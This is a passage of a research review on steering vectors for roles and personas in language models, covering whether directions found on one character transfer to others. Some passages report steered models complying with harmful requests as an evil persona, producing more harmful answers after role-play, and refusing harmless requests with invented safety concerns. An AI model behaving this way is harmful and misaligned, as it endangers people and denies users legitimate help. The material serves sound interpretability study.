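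Across all 75 roles in Qwen3-8B, the Spearman correlation between a role's level and its position on the axis is 0.947. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely.) However, the researchers used 60 of the 75 roles to build the axis, and a direction can rank the roles it was built from very well by chance. When they shuffled the level labels at random and rebuilt the axis, 13% of the shuffles produced a correlation at least as high in Qwen3-8B, and 7% did in Llama-3.1-8B. Only about one shuffle in a thousand equalled the match with the first component, so that match is much less likely to be due to chance.

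A better test is to build the axis without some roles and then check where those roles fall on it. The correlation for held-out roles was about 0.93 in both 8B models, though in Qwen the levels were no longer in perfect order. This is fairly strong evidence that the map extends to roles that weren't used to build it.

The researchers also held out whole domains. They wrote descriptions of actors at five scales in eight domains, such as healthcare and housing. They then built the axis from seven domains and checked the order of the levels in the eighth. The mean Spearman correlation ranged from 0.887 to 1.000 across the two models and the four places in the text where they read the activations. With five levels, swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9, so the order was nearly right throughout.

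But this test is easier than it sounds, because the axis may have picked up on words that recur in every domain. The description of the fourth level, for example, always concerns one regional institution that coordinates rules across jurisdictions, and little changes except the name of the domain. Wording could also have influenced the main map, because three of the five role prompts name the level outright. However, the order of the levels stayed the same with each of the five prompts alone. It also stayed the same when the model read the same continuation in every role, so it doesn't depend on different roles producing different answers.

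The steering tests used coefficients of −4 and +4 at layer 18. A judge rated each answer from 1 (personal and local concerns) to 5 (policy and large institutions). One set of prompts has 40 broad questions, such as how to deal with rising housing costs. Another has 12 questions about one person's situation, such as what a burned-out employee should do over the next few days.

| Model | Prompts | Coefficient −4 | No steering | Coefficient +4 |
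|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Broad | 4.82 | 4.90 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | Personal | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad | 3.13 | 4.53 | 4.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Personal | 1.58 | 2.00 | 3.17 |

Every score moved in the intended direction, though Qwen's scores on the broad prompts barely changed, probably because its unsteered answers were already close to the maximum. Steering along random directions or the Assistant Axis did not reproduce these shifts. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge, choosing the answer steered by +4 as the larger-scale one in 64% to 90% of comparisons.

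The largest drop came when the researchers steered Llama by −4 on the broad prompts, but 42.5% of its outputs became repetitive or incoherent. The 23 coherent answers averaged 3.00, so the shift was real, but the model was unusable at that setting. A coefficient that is safe for one model can make another incoherent. In a smaller trial with five prompts of each kind, all of Llama's outputs broke down at −8, while Qwen stayed coherent even at −12 and +12.

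None of these prompts assigns the model a role, so the results only show how steering along the axis affects the default Assistant. They don't show whether steering would make a model playing a worried parent reason like a central banker, or whether the model would keep any of the parent's character.

### The main direction depends on the list of roles

In each study, the leading direction closely resembles the researchers' own axis, but the two studies' axes are quite different from each other. *The Granularity Axis* reports a cosine between them of 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, or angles of about 77 and 70 degrees. When the researchers removed the Assistant direction from the role vectors, the vectors were still ordered by social scale.

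The most likely explanation is that the two groups sampled different characters. This is an inference, because neither group ran PCA on the other's list. For example, suppose a model represents how Assistant-like a role is along one direction and its social scale along a perpendicular one. If the roles on a list have a standard deviation of 3 in Assistant-likeness and 1 in social scale, the variances are 9 and 1, so the first component is Assistant-likeness, with 90% of the total variance. If another list had those standard deviations reversed, the first component for the same model would be social scale, also with 90%.

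The lists do differ in this way. One contains both ghosts and consultants, while the other has equal numbers of roles at five social scales and no fantastical characters. Qwen3-32B offers a useful comparison because both studies gave it the same 240 questions and used its middle layer, yet they found different leading directions. The studies also used different role prompts and filtered answers differently, so the lists may not fully explain the result.

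Lu and colleagues' map may also include social scale. Their second component in Qwen and Llama runs from swarms and hives to teenagers and amateurs, which looks like a contrast between collectives and individuals. But a hive is not much like a central bank, and neither study measured how close that component is to the granularity axis.

Other lists of traits or personas produce different leading directions. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) covers 385 traits. The first two components explain 59% of the variance and correspond to an intellectual and a social dimension. Psychologists had found the same two dimensions in human judgments of trait words in 1968. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), the personas include refusing, frustrated and emoji-using ones, and the researchers interpret the first component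 as how far a persona constrains behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a contrast between the Assistant and a set of personas but uses it only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the one true direction.

A leading component is a poor guide to what the developer's nurse character will need, because it shows the biggest difference among the characters someone chose to include. Every character could share a direction for holding a role firmly, and that direction could still be missing from the components, either because PCA subtracted it with the average or because the roles on the list hardly differ in it.

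### Placing a new character on the map

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) draws the much bolder conclusion from Lu and colleagues' map that the apparently endless range of characters is "surface variation on a handful of dimensions". If so, a new character would be a new combination of those few known dimensions, and a developer who could steer along them could steer any character.

Four to 19 components cover 70% of the variance, but the remaining 30% may contain much of what distinguishes a nurse from other roles. A component that explains little of the variance can still have a large effect on behaviour. In the steering tests of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, the part specific to each role contributed far more than the part common to all six roles.

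Lu and colleagues had Qwen, Gemma and Llama play each of the 275 roles for one turn and then asked harmful questions. The further the model had moved from the Assistant in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although both lie about equally far from the Assistant, so their positions on the axis alone could not have predicted the difference.

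A map can still help the developer choose her characters. She can collect answers from the model playing a nurse, project their mean activation onto the map's main components, and see whether the nurse lies among her development characters or well outside them. If the nurse lies well outside, the developer has reason to add characters from that region before she trusts her vector.

However, the developer can't tell from the nurse's position on the map how she will respond to steering. The roles in *The Granularity Axis* line up at least as neatly in Qwen3-8B as in Llama-3.1-8B, and the first component accounts for more of their variance in Qwen. Yet on the personal prompts, the same coefficient raised Qwen's score by only 0.50, compared with 1.17 for Llama.

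## Applying one direction while the model plays other characters

The most direct test of whether a direction transfers is to apply it, unchanged, while the model plays other characters. Lu and colleagues did this with the Assistant Axis, but mainly to get the model out of character. The developer wants a vector that changes how the model plays the nurse without taking it out of that role. Three studies from 2026 steer characters this way, and a fourth only measures a direction while the model plays them. None of them steers with a new vector for each role, which would test the method rather than the direction.

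### A preference probe trained on the Assistant

Gilg and colleagues began by measuring which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers. They showed the model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, competition mathematics and requests for harmful help. From the choices, they estimated a utility μ for each task, so that the chance of choosing task A over task B is

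P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utility each have a 50% chance, and a task that is ahead by 1 has a chance of about 84%.

Next they gave the model one task at a time, with no persona prompt, and recorded the activation h at the token that ends the user's message. They trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from it:

û = ⟨w, h⟩ + b

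The weights w form a direction in activation space, and b is a constant. On held-out tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87. The correlation was still 0.83 when the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it, so the probe does more than recognise popular topics.

To test the probe on other characters, Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of 15 candidate personas, grouped similar ones and chose six with varied preferences. The six are a mathematician, a strategist who craves power, a contrarian, a slacker, an evil persona, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. No two have utilities that correlate above 0.51.

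### Reading preferences under other personas

A probe trained on the Assistant could predict a mathematician's preferences just because the Assistant and the mathematician like similar tasks. Gilg and colleagues therefore compared the probe's accuracy with the correlation between the two characters' utilities, which is roughly the score a probe would get if it always predicted the Assistant's preferences.

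The evil persona is the most informative case because its utilities have a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's. A probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should do worse than chance on it. Instead, the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's own utilities, so the probe evidently picks up something about how much the current persona likes a task. But that correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities.

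The researchers then trained a separate probe on each of the seven characters (the Assistant and the six personas) and tested every probe on every character. In all 42 pairings of a probe with a character it wasn't trained on, the probe did better than the correlation between the two characters' utilities. The average correlation was about 0.44.

These probes' predictions also reflected much of the training character's preferences. In the 30 combinations that don't involve the Assistant, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training character's preferences and only 0.43 with those of the character the model was playing. This is expected under the earlier model of shared and peculiar parts, since a direction from a single character includes all of that character's peculiar part.

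A probe's accuracy on its own character was a poor predictor of how well it transferred to others. The slacker's probe was the most accurate on its own persona and the least accurate on the other personas, while the contrarian's probe showed the reverse pattern. Transfer between two personas could also be unequal. For the evil persona and the mathematician, the correlation differed by 0.45 depending on whose probe was applied to the other.

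With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, probes trained on four personas had an average correlation of 0.71 on other personas, compared with 0.49 for probes trained on one. This is a real case of the pattern in the worked example, where spreading the same number of answers over more characters gave a better direction.

The average cosine between two characters' probes was only 0.09, which would have suggested much worse transfer. If we treat the probes like the vectors in the worked example, each probe's peculiar part would have about ten times the squared length of the shared part. Gilg and colleagues point out that probes with quite different weights can read the same information, so a low cosine is weak evidence that they won't transfer.

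### Steering choices under six personas

Gilg and colleagues steered the model with a probe from layer 23, trained only on the Assistant, and applied it to the two tasks with opposite signs, as described earlier. At the strongest setting, the added vector was 6% as long as a typical activation.

Going from the most negative to the most positive steering setting changed the chance of choosing a task by an average of 0.90 across the six personas, with a range of 0.81 to 0.96. This is strong evidence that a direction found on one character can control a specific choice while the model plays others.

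It also seems unlikely that the vector just makes the model obey its persona prompt. If it did, the evil persona should have moved towards the harmful task whichever task the researchers boosted, but it chose the harmless task when they boosted that one. The vector may partly make a task more noticeable rather than more attractive, and Gilg and colleagues say they can't rule out every explanation of that kind.

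Steering both tasks at once pushes nearly every choice to its limit, which hides differences between personas. Steering only one task had about half the effect, and showed that a coefficient with no apparent effect on one persona can clearly affect another. When both tasks were harmless, boosting one left the Assistant's chance of choosing it at about 50% but raised the evil persona's above 70%. The Assistant probably likes most harmless tasks already, so the vector has little to add.

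The researchers didn't fix the range of coefficients in advance, and they call it exploratory. They chose the layer using 50 pairs of tasks and coefficients up to 0.05, then added 0.06 after seeing the results on the 150 pairs used for evaluation. Some tasks appear in both sets. A change of 0.90 is much too large to come from picking the best of a few coefficients, but the exact figure probably overstates the effect somewhat.

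The choice of personas is a more serious limitation. There are only six, and their prompts state which tasks they like. The mathematician's prompt, for instance, includes a preference for one hard problem over a thousand words of prose. A typical nurse prompt would describe her job and manner, but perhaps not whether she prefers algebra to poetry. Nobody has shown that the vector controls the nurse's choices equally well, though the varied tastes of the six personas make it plausible.

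### A failed transfer may be a failed setting

An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, got much worse results on the same model. Its personas included a sadist called Damien Kross, which is also the name of the later paper's evil persona. The Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.16 with the sadist's preferences, about what a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences would get in the later study. The earlier probe came from layer 31 rather than 32 and read a different token at the end of the prompt. The two studies also used different sets of tasks, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

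In that earlier report, a probe trained on a villain reached 0.68 on the sadist. So the choice of development character matters a good deal, and a direction from a character that resembles the target may work much better than one from the default Assistant.

Steering was also weak. It shifted the Assistant's choices by about 17 percentage points, even though the researchers used only pairs on which the model was already undecided. The later paper found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26, so using a probe from layer 31 may explain much of the gap. If the researchers had tested the earlier vector only on new personas, they might have concluded that it didn't transfer, when it barely worked even on the Assistant. A developer who tests a vector on a new character should therefore also rerun it on the original one with the same settings.

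A probe that predicts preferences well can still be poor at steering them. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the Assistant's probe predicted held-out utilities with a correlation of 0.946, slightly better than on Gemma, but steering along it changed choices by at most 0.06. Raising the coefficient up to 40 times its usual maximum didn't help much. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may call for a different steering method. Still, Gemma is the only model on which anyone has shown that this preference vector steers other personas.

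### The same vector with different results

Gilg and colleagues also added the vector while Gemma answered open-ended prompts, which have a less obvious intended outcome than a choice between two tasks. A judge scored each answer for evilness from 1 to 5. Under the evil persona, a coefficient of +0.03 raised the average score from 3.14 to 4.9 on prompts that ask the model to reflect on itself. With the default Assistant, the score stayed at 1.02 at every coefficient.

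The Assistant did change in other ways. With strong negative steering, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify refusing. With strong positive steering, it turned down work it considered beneath it. The vector therefore seems to affect how the current character feels about what it is doing, and how that feeling shows in behavior depends on the character. Positive steering makes the evil persona more eager to be cruel, while it makes the Assistant more willing and, when the steering is strong, haughty.

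Another explanation is that the vector removes the model's reluctance to play the evil role. When asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model refused to answer as the evil persona, while the steered model answered by praising well-timed misfortune and betrayal. Both effects probably contribute. Only the evil persona has evilness scores to compare, and the only evidence that a contrarian becomes more contrarian is a set of example answers.

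If the vector amplifies whatever the character cares about, it should make a caring nurse more caring. But if it mainly removes refusals, it may do little for a nurse, because the model doesn't refuse to play one.

In either case, a test on one character can miss what the vector does to another. Someone who measured evilness only on the Assistant would conclude that the vector had no effect on evilness. Compliance with harmful requests shows the same problem. At a coefficient of +0.03, the Assistant complied with 45% of these requests, while the evil persona, which had complied with none before steering, complied with 95%.

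So two characters can respond to a vector through the same internal direction and still behave differently. The developer can call that a success only if she intended it.

Even the claim that the characters share a mechanism needs some care. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from the default Gemma model's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same. Steering with this direction can change the model's choices, but the model evidently doesn't need it to make them. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation is spread over many other directions.

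### A user vector that makes users more alike

Companies often test chatbots on simulated users, which are language models told to act as customers or students. These simulated users tend to behave like assistants, writing long, polite messages and rarely losing patience. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with one vector for users in general.

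Qwen 3.5 9B read 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, balanced across 24 topics, and reflected on each one once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. The vector is the average activation at the first token of the user reflections minus the average at the first token of the assistant reflections. As in the usual method, the subtraction cancels out most of the topic.

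Steering with this vector at layer 11 made the model's requests shorter, more casual and less crammed with detail. On a scale of 1 to 5, human raters scored unsteered requests at 2.23 for these qualities and strongly steered ones at 3.77. Part of the gain came from steered requests reusing more of the task description's wording.

In a harder test, the model played a struggling student in a mathematics lesson, and a judge compared each simulated conversation with a real student's. Strong steering raised the score for similarity in writing style from 2.10 to 2.33 out of 5, but the score for similarity in how the student interacts stayed at 3.13. Describing the individual student in the prompt and having the model reason step by step raised the scores much more, to 3.26 and 3.61.

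Jeong and colleagues also counted how often students expressed doubt, misunderstood something, made a mistake or asked for clarification. The table gives the share of messages that contain each behaviour.

| | Doubt | Misunderstanding | Mistake | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 33.7% | 21.5% | 9.7% | 37.1% |
| No steering | 39.4% | 3.6% | 12.7% | 75.1% |
| Strong steering | 57.2% | 18.9% | 24.7% | 73.2% |

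Steering itself exaggerates the instructed behaviour by about 11 percentage points on average. They report 17.9 points, but that figure matches, apart from rounding, the average difference between the steered and real students in the table. The unsteered student already accounted for about 7 of those points, mostly because it asked so many questions.

Shortfalls also cancel excesses in the average. If we ignore the direction of each difference, the simulated student is 16 points away from the real ones without steering and 19 points away with it. Steering made doubt and mistakes much less realistic but misunderstandings much more realistic, so the vector is better described as distorting the mix of behaviours than as making everything worse.

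The individual profiles test unseen characters more directly, because the vector came from general reflections, not from these particular students. When the prompt described a student's writing style, strong steering lowered the overall similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20. When it described how the student interacts, weak steering raised similarity slightly, from 3.19 to 3.24, and strong steering lowered it to 2.97.

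A judge also ranked four versions of each conversation, with steering ranging from none to strong, by how clearly they showed a feature of the student's profile. The strongly steered version came last in 38% to 39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if steering made no difference. The unsteered version came first in about a third of cases. Strong steering thus makes the students more like users in general and less like their profiles. Shorter messages may be part of the reason, since they leave less room for individual habits.

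The vector also made the model less sensitive to whether a user had a reason to give up. When shown real conversations and asked whether the user would continue, the unsteered model predicted that the user would leave early in 27% of the conversations where the user got what they wanted and 52% of those where the chatbot had failed them. Strong steering raised these rates to 56% and 69%.

These results suggest that a vector for holding a role firmly could turn the developer's nurse into a generic one, and a judge who checks only whether the answer sounds like a nurse would score that highly. She also needs to check whether this particular nurse is still recognisable. A weak coefficient is less helpful but seems to do less damage.

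### Personality vectors on 26 characters

Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing*, steered more characters than the other studies did, using vectors built without data from any of those characters. They used the Big Five, a standard description of personality in five dimensions, each with six narrower facets. For each facet, a language model wrote 250 short first-person sentences that express it and 250 that express the opposite in the same situations.

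Tang and colleagues turned these sentences into vectors in two ways. The simpler method takes the usual difference between mean activations. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They selected the features that best separate the two kinds of sentence, trained a vector on them, and converted it back into an ordinary steering vector. Before each answer, the model selected the facets relevant to the question, and the researchers added only the vectors for those facets.

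The vectors were tested on 26 role-played characters, using interview questions about personality. A character counted as correct only if the judge's ratings matched its known profile on all five dimensions. The table shows the results for questions that describe a concrete situation. The last column is the share of Mistral's answers with faults such as repetition or breaking character.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, correct | Mistral-7B, correct | Mistral-7B, faulty answers |
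|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt only | 7.7% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Personality described in prompt | 30.7% | 42.3% | 1.3% |
| Mean-difference vectors | 76.9% | 84.7% | 25.6% |
| Autoencoder vectors | 76.9% | 80.8% | 3.1% |
| Mean-difference vectors and description | 81.0% | 46.2% | 1.4% |
| Autoencoder vectors and description | 88.5% | 88.5% | 3.8% |

On Qwen, either kind of vector raised the number of correct characters from 2 to 20 out of 26. The vectors came from generic sentences and not from any character, so this is good evidence that such personality directions work while the model plays a role. But the characters weren't fully unseen. Tang and colleagues compared steering coefficients by their effect on role-playing performance and describe no separate characters for tuning, so the 26 probably influenced the steering strength they report.

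Tuning is unlikely to explain a jump from 2 characters to 20, but it could easily explain the smaller differences between methods, since 81.0% and 88.5% are only two characters apart. Besides building the vectors differently, the researchers added the mean-difference vectors at every layer and the autoencoder vectors at only one, which may be why the mean-difference vectors caused so many faulty answers on Mistral.

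Oddly, the score on Mistral fell from 84.7% to 46.2% when the prompt also described the character's personality. Tang and colleagues think the prompt interfered with the vectors. But the vectors and description together scored almost the same as the description alone on every measure, including the rate of faulty answers, as they would if the vectors were barely active, perhaps because the coefficient was much lower in that condition. Either way, a coefficient that suits a vector on its own may need retuning for a different prompt.

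The score also covers only part of a character. If two characters had the same five personality ratings, identical answers would count as correct for both. The developer could use vectors like these to make her nurse more conscientious, but this test wouldn't measure whether the character still talks like a nurse.

### Characters in the prompt and characters in the weights

The characters so far existed only in the prompt, but a developer can also train a character into the model's weights. The evidence that directions transfer to such characters is mixed. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied it to eleven versions that another group had trained to have personalities such as sarcastic or loving. On all eleven, the probe scored higher than the correlation between the original model's preferences and that version's, though the researchers used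 the best layer for each. For one malicious version, the correlation was −0.14 and the probe scored 0.25.

By contrast, probes did not transfer between Qwen-3.5-122B's default Assistant and a version of the model trained to be a sadist. The Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the Assistant's. Each probe worked well on its own character, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. The two experiments used different models and different training, so it's hard to say why only one showed transfer.

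In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether a model that plays Darwin comes to represent Darwin's mistaken beliefs as true. They trained a linear truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, using the ordinary model with no persona. They then applied the probe while the model played 15 historical personas, ten of them real people and five typical figures of an era, so all 15 were new to the probe. They also compared several ways of creating the same characters.

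The false statements written for each persona included some that the person would have believed, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether, and others on similar topics that the person would have rejected. The probe's scores are scaled so that ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1.

A system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, with little change in how it represented truth. Training the model on 300 answers in character gave similar results. The training shifted its representation of statements the character would have believed by only 0.05 towards the true end. When challenged on these beliefs, the trained model stood by them 14% of the time.

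Open Character Training, a more thorough method, had a larger effect. It trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself. After this training, the shift was 0.124 and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time. For comparison, the researchers also gave a model narrow training known to make it broadly malicious, an effect called emergent misalignment. This training shifted false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28, although the model wasn't playing a historical character.

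The truth direction also changed more under the more thorough Open Character Training than under the simpler training. Across the 15 personas, probes retrained after the simpler training had an average cosine of 0.82 with the original, compared with 0.40 after Open Character Training. Sturgeon and colleagues did not steer with these probes, but the change gives some reason to expect that a vector from the ordinary model will work better on characters in a prompt than on ones trained this thoroughly.

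The results seem to conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a direction for factual answers could reverse when the model changed roles. But Lampinen and colleagues' direction predicts whether the model is about to answer yes or no, while Sturgeon and colleagues read the model's activations at the end of a finished statement. A model can represent what is true while preparing to output something false, so a direction tied to the answer should be more sensitive to the role.

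The original truth probe also showed no clear sign of one effect of Open Character Training. The trained characters came to treat some modern facts as less true, and denied such facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the ordinary model did. The retrained probes detected this change.

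## One vector per role: do the method and its settings carry over?

A developer who doubts that one vector can work for every character can give each character its own. The method then has to work on each new character. Ideally, the same layer and coefficient would work too, because searching for new settings means generating and scoring hundreds of answers per character.

### Getting the same vector twice

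An extraction method must give consistent vectors for the same role if it is to be useful for new ones. To test this, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted the vector for each of their six occupations 30 times. At every temperature above 0 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token), two extractions of the same role had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 or higher on both models. Every extraction was also closer to its own role's average than to any other role's, even for similar roles such as lawyer and law professor. A single extraction therefore gives nearly the same vector as the average of 30.

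They also wanted the vector to represent the role and not just its subject. This is why they gave the role's own field and the other fields equal weight, although 83% of the questions come from the other fields:

v = 0.5 · v_own + 0.5 · v_other

On Qwen, the own-field and other-field vectors of the same role had an average cosine of 0.79, compared with 0.37 when they came from different roles. So the lawyer vector contains more than legal vocabulary, since much of it is also present when the lawyer answers questions about athletics. On Llama the difference was smaller, with cosines of 0.77 and 0.55. Nobody steered with an unbalanced vector, so it isn't clear whether balancing improves behaviour. It may matter little, since the average vector from own-field questions alone has a cosine of 0.96 with the balanced one.

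The procedure worked less well for some roles. On Llama at a temperature of 0.5, only 3 of the cashier's 30 other-field vectors were closest to the cashier's own-field average. A cashier probably has little distinctive to say about corporate law. In 20% to 28% of the answers used to compute its vectors, Llama also announced its role with phrases such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer", so those vectors may partly encode the announcement.

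The researchers also loosened the answer filter. An earlier version kept only answers with the top role score, and on Llama at a temperature of 1.5, no role had the ten answers the procedure requires. The later version also accepts the second-highest score. The researchers apparently chose this rule while looking at the six occupations, so those occupations would count as development characters for the procedure as well as for the layer and strength.

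### A sound vector may still not steer

Llama's vectors were about as reproducible as Qwen's, yet they hardly steered the model. The 7.0-point gain came only at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. There was no detectable gain at 0.5 or 1.0. In an exploratory search over layers and strengths, steering raised the average role score in 37 of 70 combinations on Qwen and in none of 103 on Llama.

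To test whether the problem was specific to roles, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used the same method to build a vector for answering in French. At one strength, it produced clean, coherent French in 77% of Qwen's answers. On Llama, it produced none at any strength. The problem therefore seems to lie in how this method works on Llama, not in roles themselves.

Other methods do steer Llama 3.1 8B. Bas and Novak got high scores for personality traits on it, using a vector that contrasts prompts for a behaviour with prompts for its opposite or for neutral behaviour. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues subtracted the model's default answers instead, and suggest that a two-sided contrast might work better. So if a method fails on a nurse, the cause may be the model or what was subtracted, which is another reason to rerun the method on the characters it was developed on.

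The developer would save effort if she could spot a weak nurse vector without generating any steered answers. Bas and Novak tested one possible sign: how far apart the positive and negative examples behind a vector are. Across their 50 targets, this separation had a correlation of −0.045 with steering success. With so few targets, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to +0.24, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. Braun found that well-separated directions do steer better, but he studied other behaviours on an older Llama model. Even if his finding holds in general, the developer can't skip the steering test, because Llama's role vectors were clearly separated and still failed.

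### One coefficient for every role

In *Role Steering of Language Models for Social Simulations*, Song, Parwani and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of one procedure on many roles. They defined a profile for each of 275 roles, extracted the vectors from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and asked the steered model 228 questions that aren't tied to any role. GPT-4.1-mini generated reference answers in each role and also rated how well the steered answers fitted the profile, so the scores partly reflect how that one model represents each character.

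Averaged over all roles and coefficients, the role vectors scored 63.2, while a control that steered along the Assistant Axis scored 41.1. The control doesn't aim at any particular role, so the gap is good evidence that the role-specific content of the vectors matters. The gap may exaggerate how much it matters, because the averages include the larger coefficients, where the control's vocabulary became much less varied.

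The developer could easily miss the 38 roles that, unlike most, got worse as the steering grew stronger. If she tuned on three roles drawn at random from the list, she would have a 64% chance of picking none of the 38 and concluding that stronger steering is better. With 20 roles, that chance falls to about 5%.

Song and colleagues use each role's own scores to pass or flag its settings, so they don't measure how well a coefficient chosen on some roles works on others. Someone could measure this with the same scores by choosing the coefficient on half of the roles and checking it on the other half.

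Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used one strength for all six of their roles. They chose the most successful strength that kept average coherence above a set minimum. At the strength they chose for Qwen, the role-specific part of the vector raised success by 3.3 points for one occupation and by 50.0 for another. The weakly steered role may have needed a higher strength, or it may be hard to steer at any strength, and we can't tell which from results at a single strength.

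The best strength also changed with the conditions, even for the same roles. On Qwen, the rule gave a strength of 0.3 at temperatures up to 1.0 but only 0.1 at 1.5, where steering had no detectable effect. On Llama at temperature 0, the researchers used 0.5 for single answers and 0.15 for long conversations. If the lawyer needs a different strength for longer conversations, the developer has little reason to assume that the lawyer's strength will suit a nurse.

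A cautious developer might instead find the coefficient that suits each character and use the lowest one for all of them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) includes an informal check of this idea on families of related models trained to behave in unusual ways. The highest coefficient that kept the text coherent often differed between members of a family. Applying the lowest of these to the whole family tended to weaken the clearest steering results, while applying the highest did not strengthen the weak ones. Characters may not follow the same pattern, but if they do, a low shared coefficient would weaken steering most for the characters that steer best.

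### Characters that respond poorly

Bas and Novak used the same procedure for all 50 targets and always steered at layer 15. They built each vector from five prompts that encourage the behaviour and five that don't, with 20 questions for each prompt. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed the target, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Kind of target | Steering | Prompt, same model |
|---|---|---|
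| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The procedure that worked for traits did much worse on characters. Even a familiar profession such as doctor scored at least 40 points lower with steering than with a prompt, which suggests that steering may also do poorly on the nurse.

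Some of this shortfall may arise because steering damaged the answers, rather than because it failed to produce the character. Over all targets, steering reduced average coherence to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompts. Relevance to the user's question fell from around 80 to 44.0.

*Cool as a Cucumber* studied how models role-play objects, animals, groups and people. The models first answered questions about their inner lives while playing socks, elm trees, dragons, lawyers and others. When the role prompt was removed, the model gave the words of those same answers a much lower probability. Adding the role's vector restored most of the expected probabilities, but it worked least well for roles such as lawyer, biologist and dragon.

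This ranking held for six ways of computing the vectors, so it probably isn't specific to one method. It also held on a word-guessing task that wasn't used to derive the vectors. The degree to which a role has a mind mattered more than how physically animate it is, and roles with goals were especially hard to steer.

The study's author suggests that training data describes so many different physicians that the role covers a broad range of inner lives, whereas the few texts that give a sock feelings agree more closely. Or a lawyer prompt may change the model's answers only slightly. Assistant-like roles did give the answers closest to the unprompted model's, and the model sometimes even denied that lawyers have inner experiences. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a dragon isn't much like an assistant.

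Pirates, lawyers, ghosts and nurses all have minds and goals, so the developer's characters may all be in the group that is hardest to steer. A long list with many objects and animals could make her procedure look better than it is for the characters she needs.

### Does steering supply knowledge?

Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering shifts dispositions but has trouble supplying knowledge. This would account for the gap between traits and characters, since neuroticism affects how a model talks about any subject, while playing Marie Curie requires facts about her life and work.

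Their scores fit this account, but the comparison doesn't test it directly, because traits and public figures differ in other ways too. A prompt that names Curie passes through every layer of the model, while the vector enters only at layer 15. If earlier layers help recall facts, the vector may enter too late to affect that part of the recall. Bas and Novak acknowledge that a search over layers might improve the results for characters that now seem unsteerable.

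The occupational vectors partly test whether steering can draw on professional knowledge. On Qwen at a temperature of 1.0, steering raised the success rate from 18.9% to 55.6% on questions from the role's own field, and from 7.3% to 27.3% on questions from other fields. If steering couldn't draw on professional knowledge at all, the gain should have been smaller on questions from the role's own field. But a question about a merger, for example, already brings company law into the context, so steering may still be unable to introduce knowledge that the context doesn't supply.

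The dragon's vector was among the weakest, although playing a dragon requires no biographical knowledge or professional training. Lack of knowledge is therefore at most one reason why steering works badly for some characters.

Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?*, tested knowledge more directly. They built vectors for 29 roles, including a nurse, on seven models. For each role, a language model wrote 128 short requests that someone in that role might make. The role's vector is the mean activation on these requests minus the mean on 128 general ones. The nurse vector therefore reflects what a nurse might ask about, not how the model behaves when it plays a nurse.

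They fixed the coefficient at 1 and searched for the best layer and token position separately for each role. A candidate vector qualified only if adding it raised accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions from the role's field and removing its direction from the activations did not. For each role, they kept the qualifying vector with the largest gain. Every role was therefore a development character for the choice of layer, so the results can't show whether one layer would work for all of them.

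On exam questions set aside for testing, the vectors improved accuracy in the role's own field and sometimes in other fields. The nurse vector and four other medical vectors also improved Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a separate medical exam, on which it scored 52% without steering. So a vector can help a model use what it knows. But each exam question states its topic, and gains in unrelated fields suggest that the vectors partly improve question answering in general. These tests did not include new occupations.

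Potertì and colleagues also asked each model what an arbitrary symbol represents while adding a role vector at three times the usual strength. With the chemist vector, Llama 3.1 8B described the symbol as a kind of chemical radical. This shows that the vector carries a chemical meaning, but not that the model would talk or reason like a chemist.

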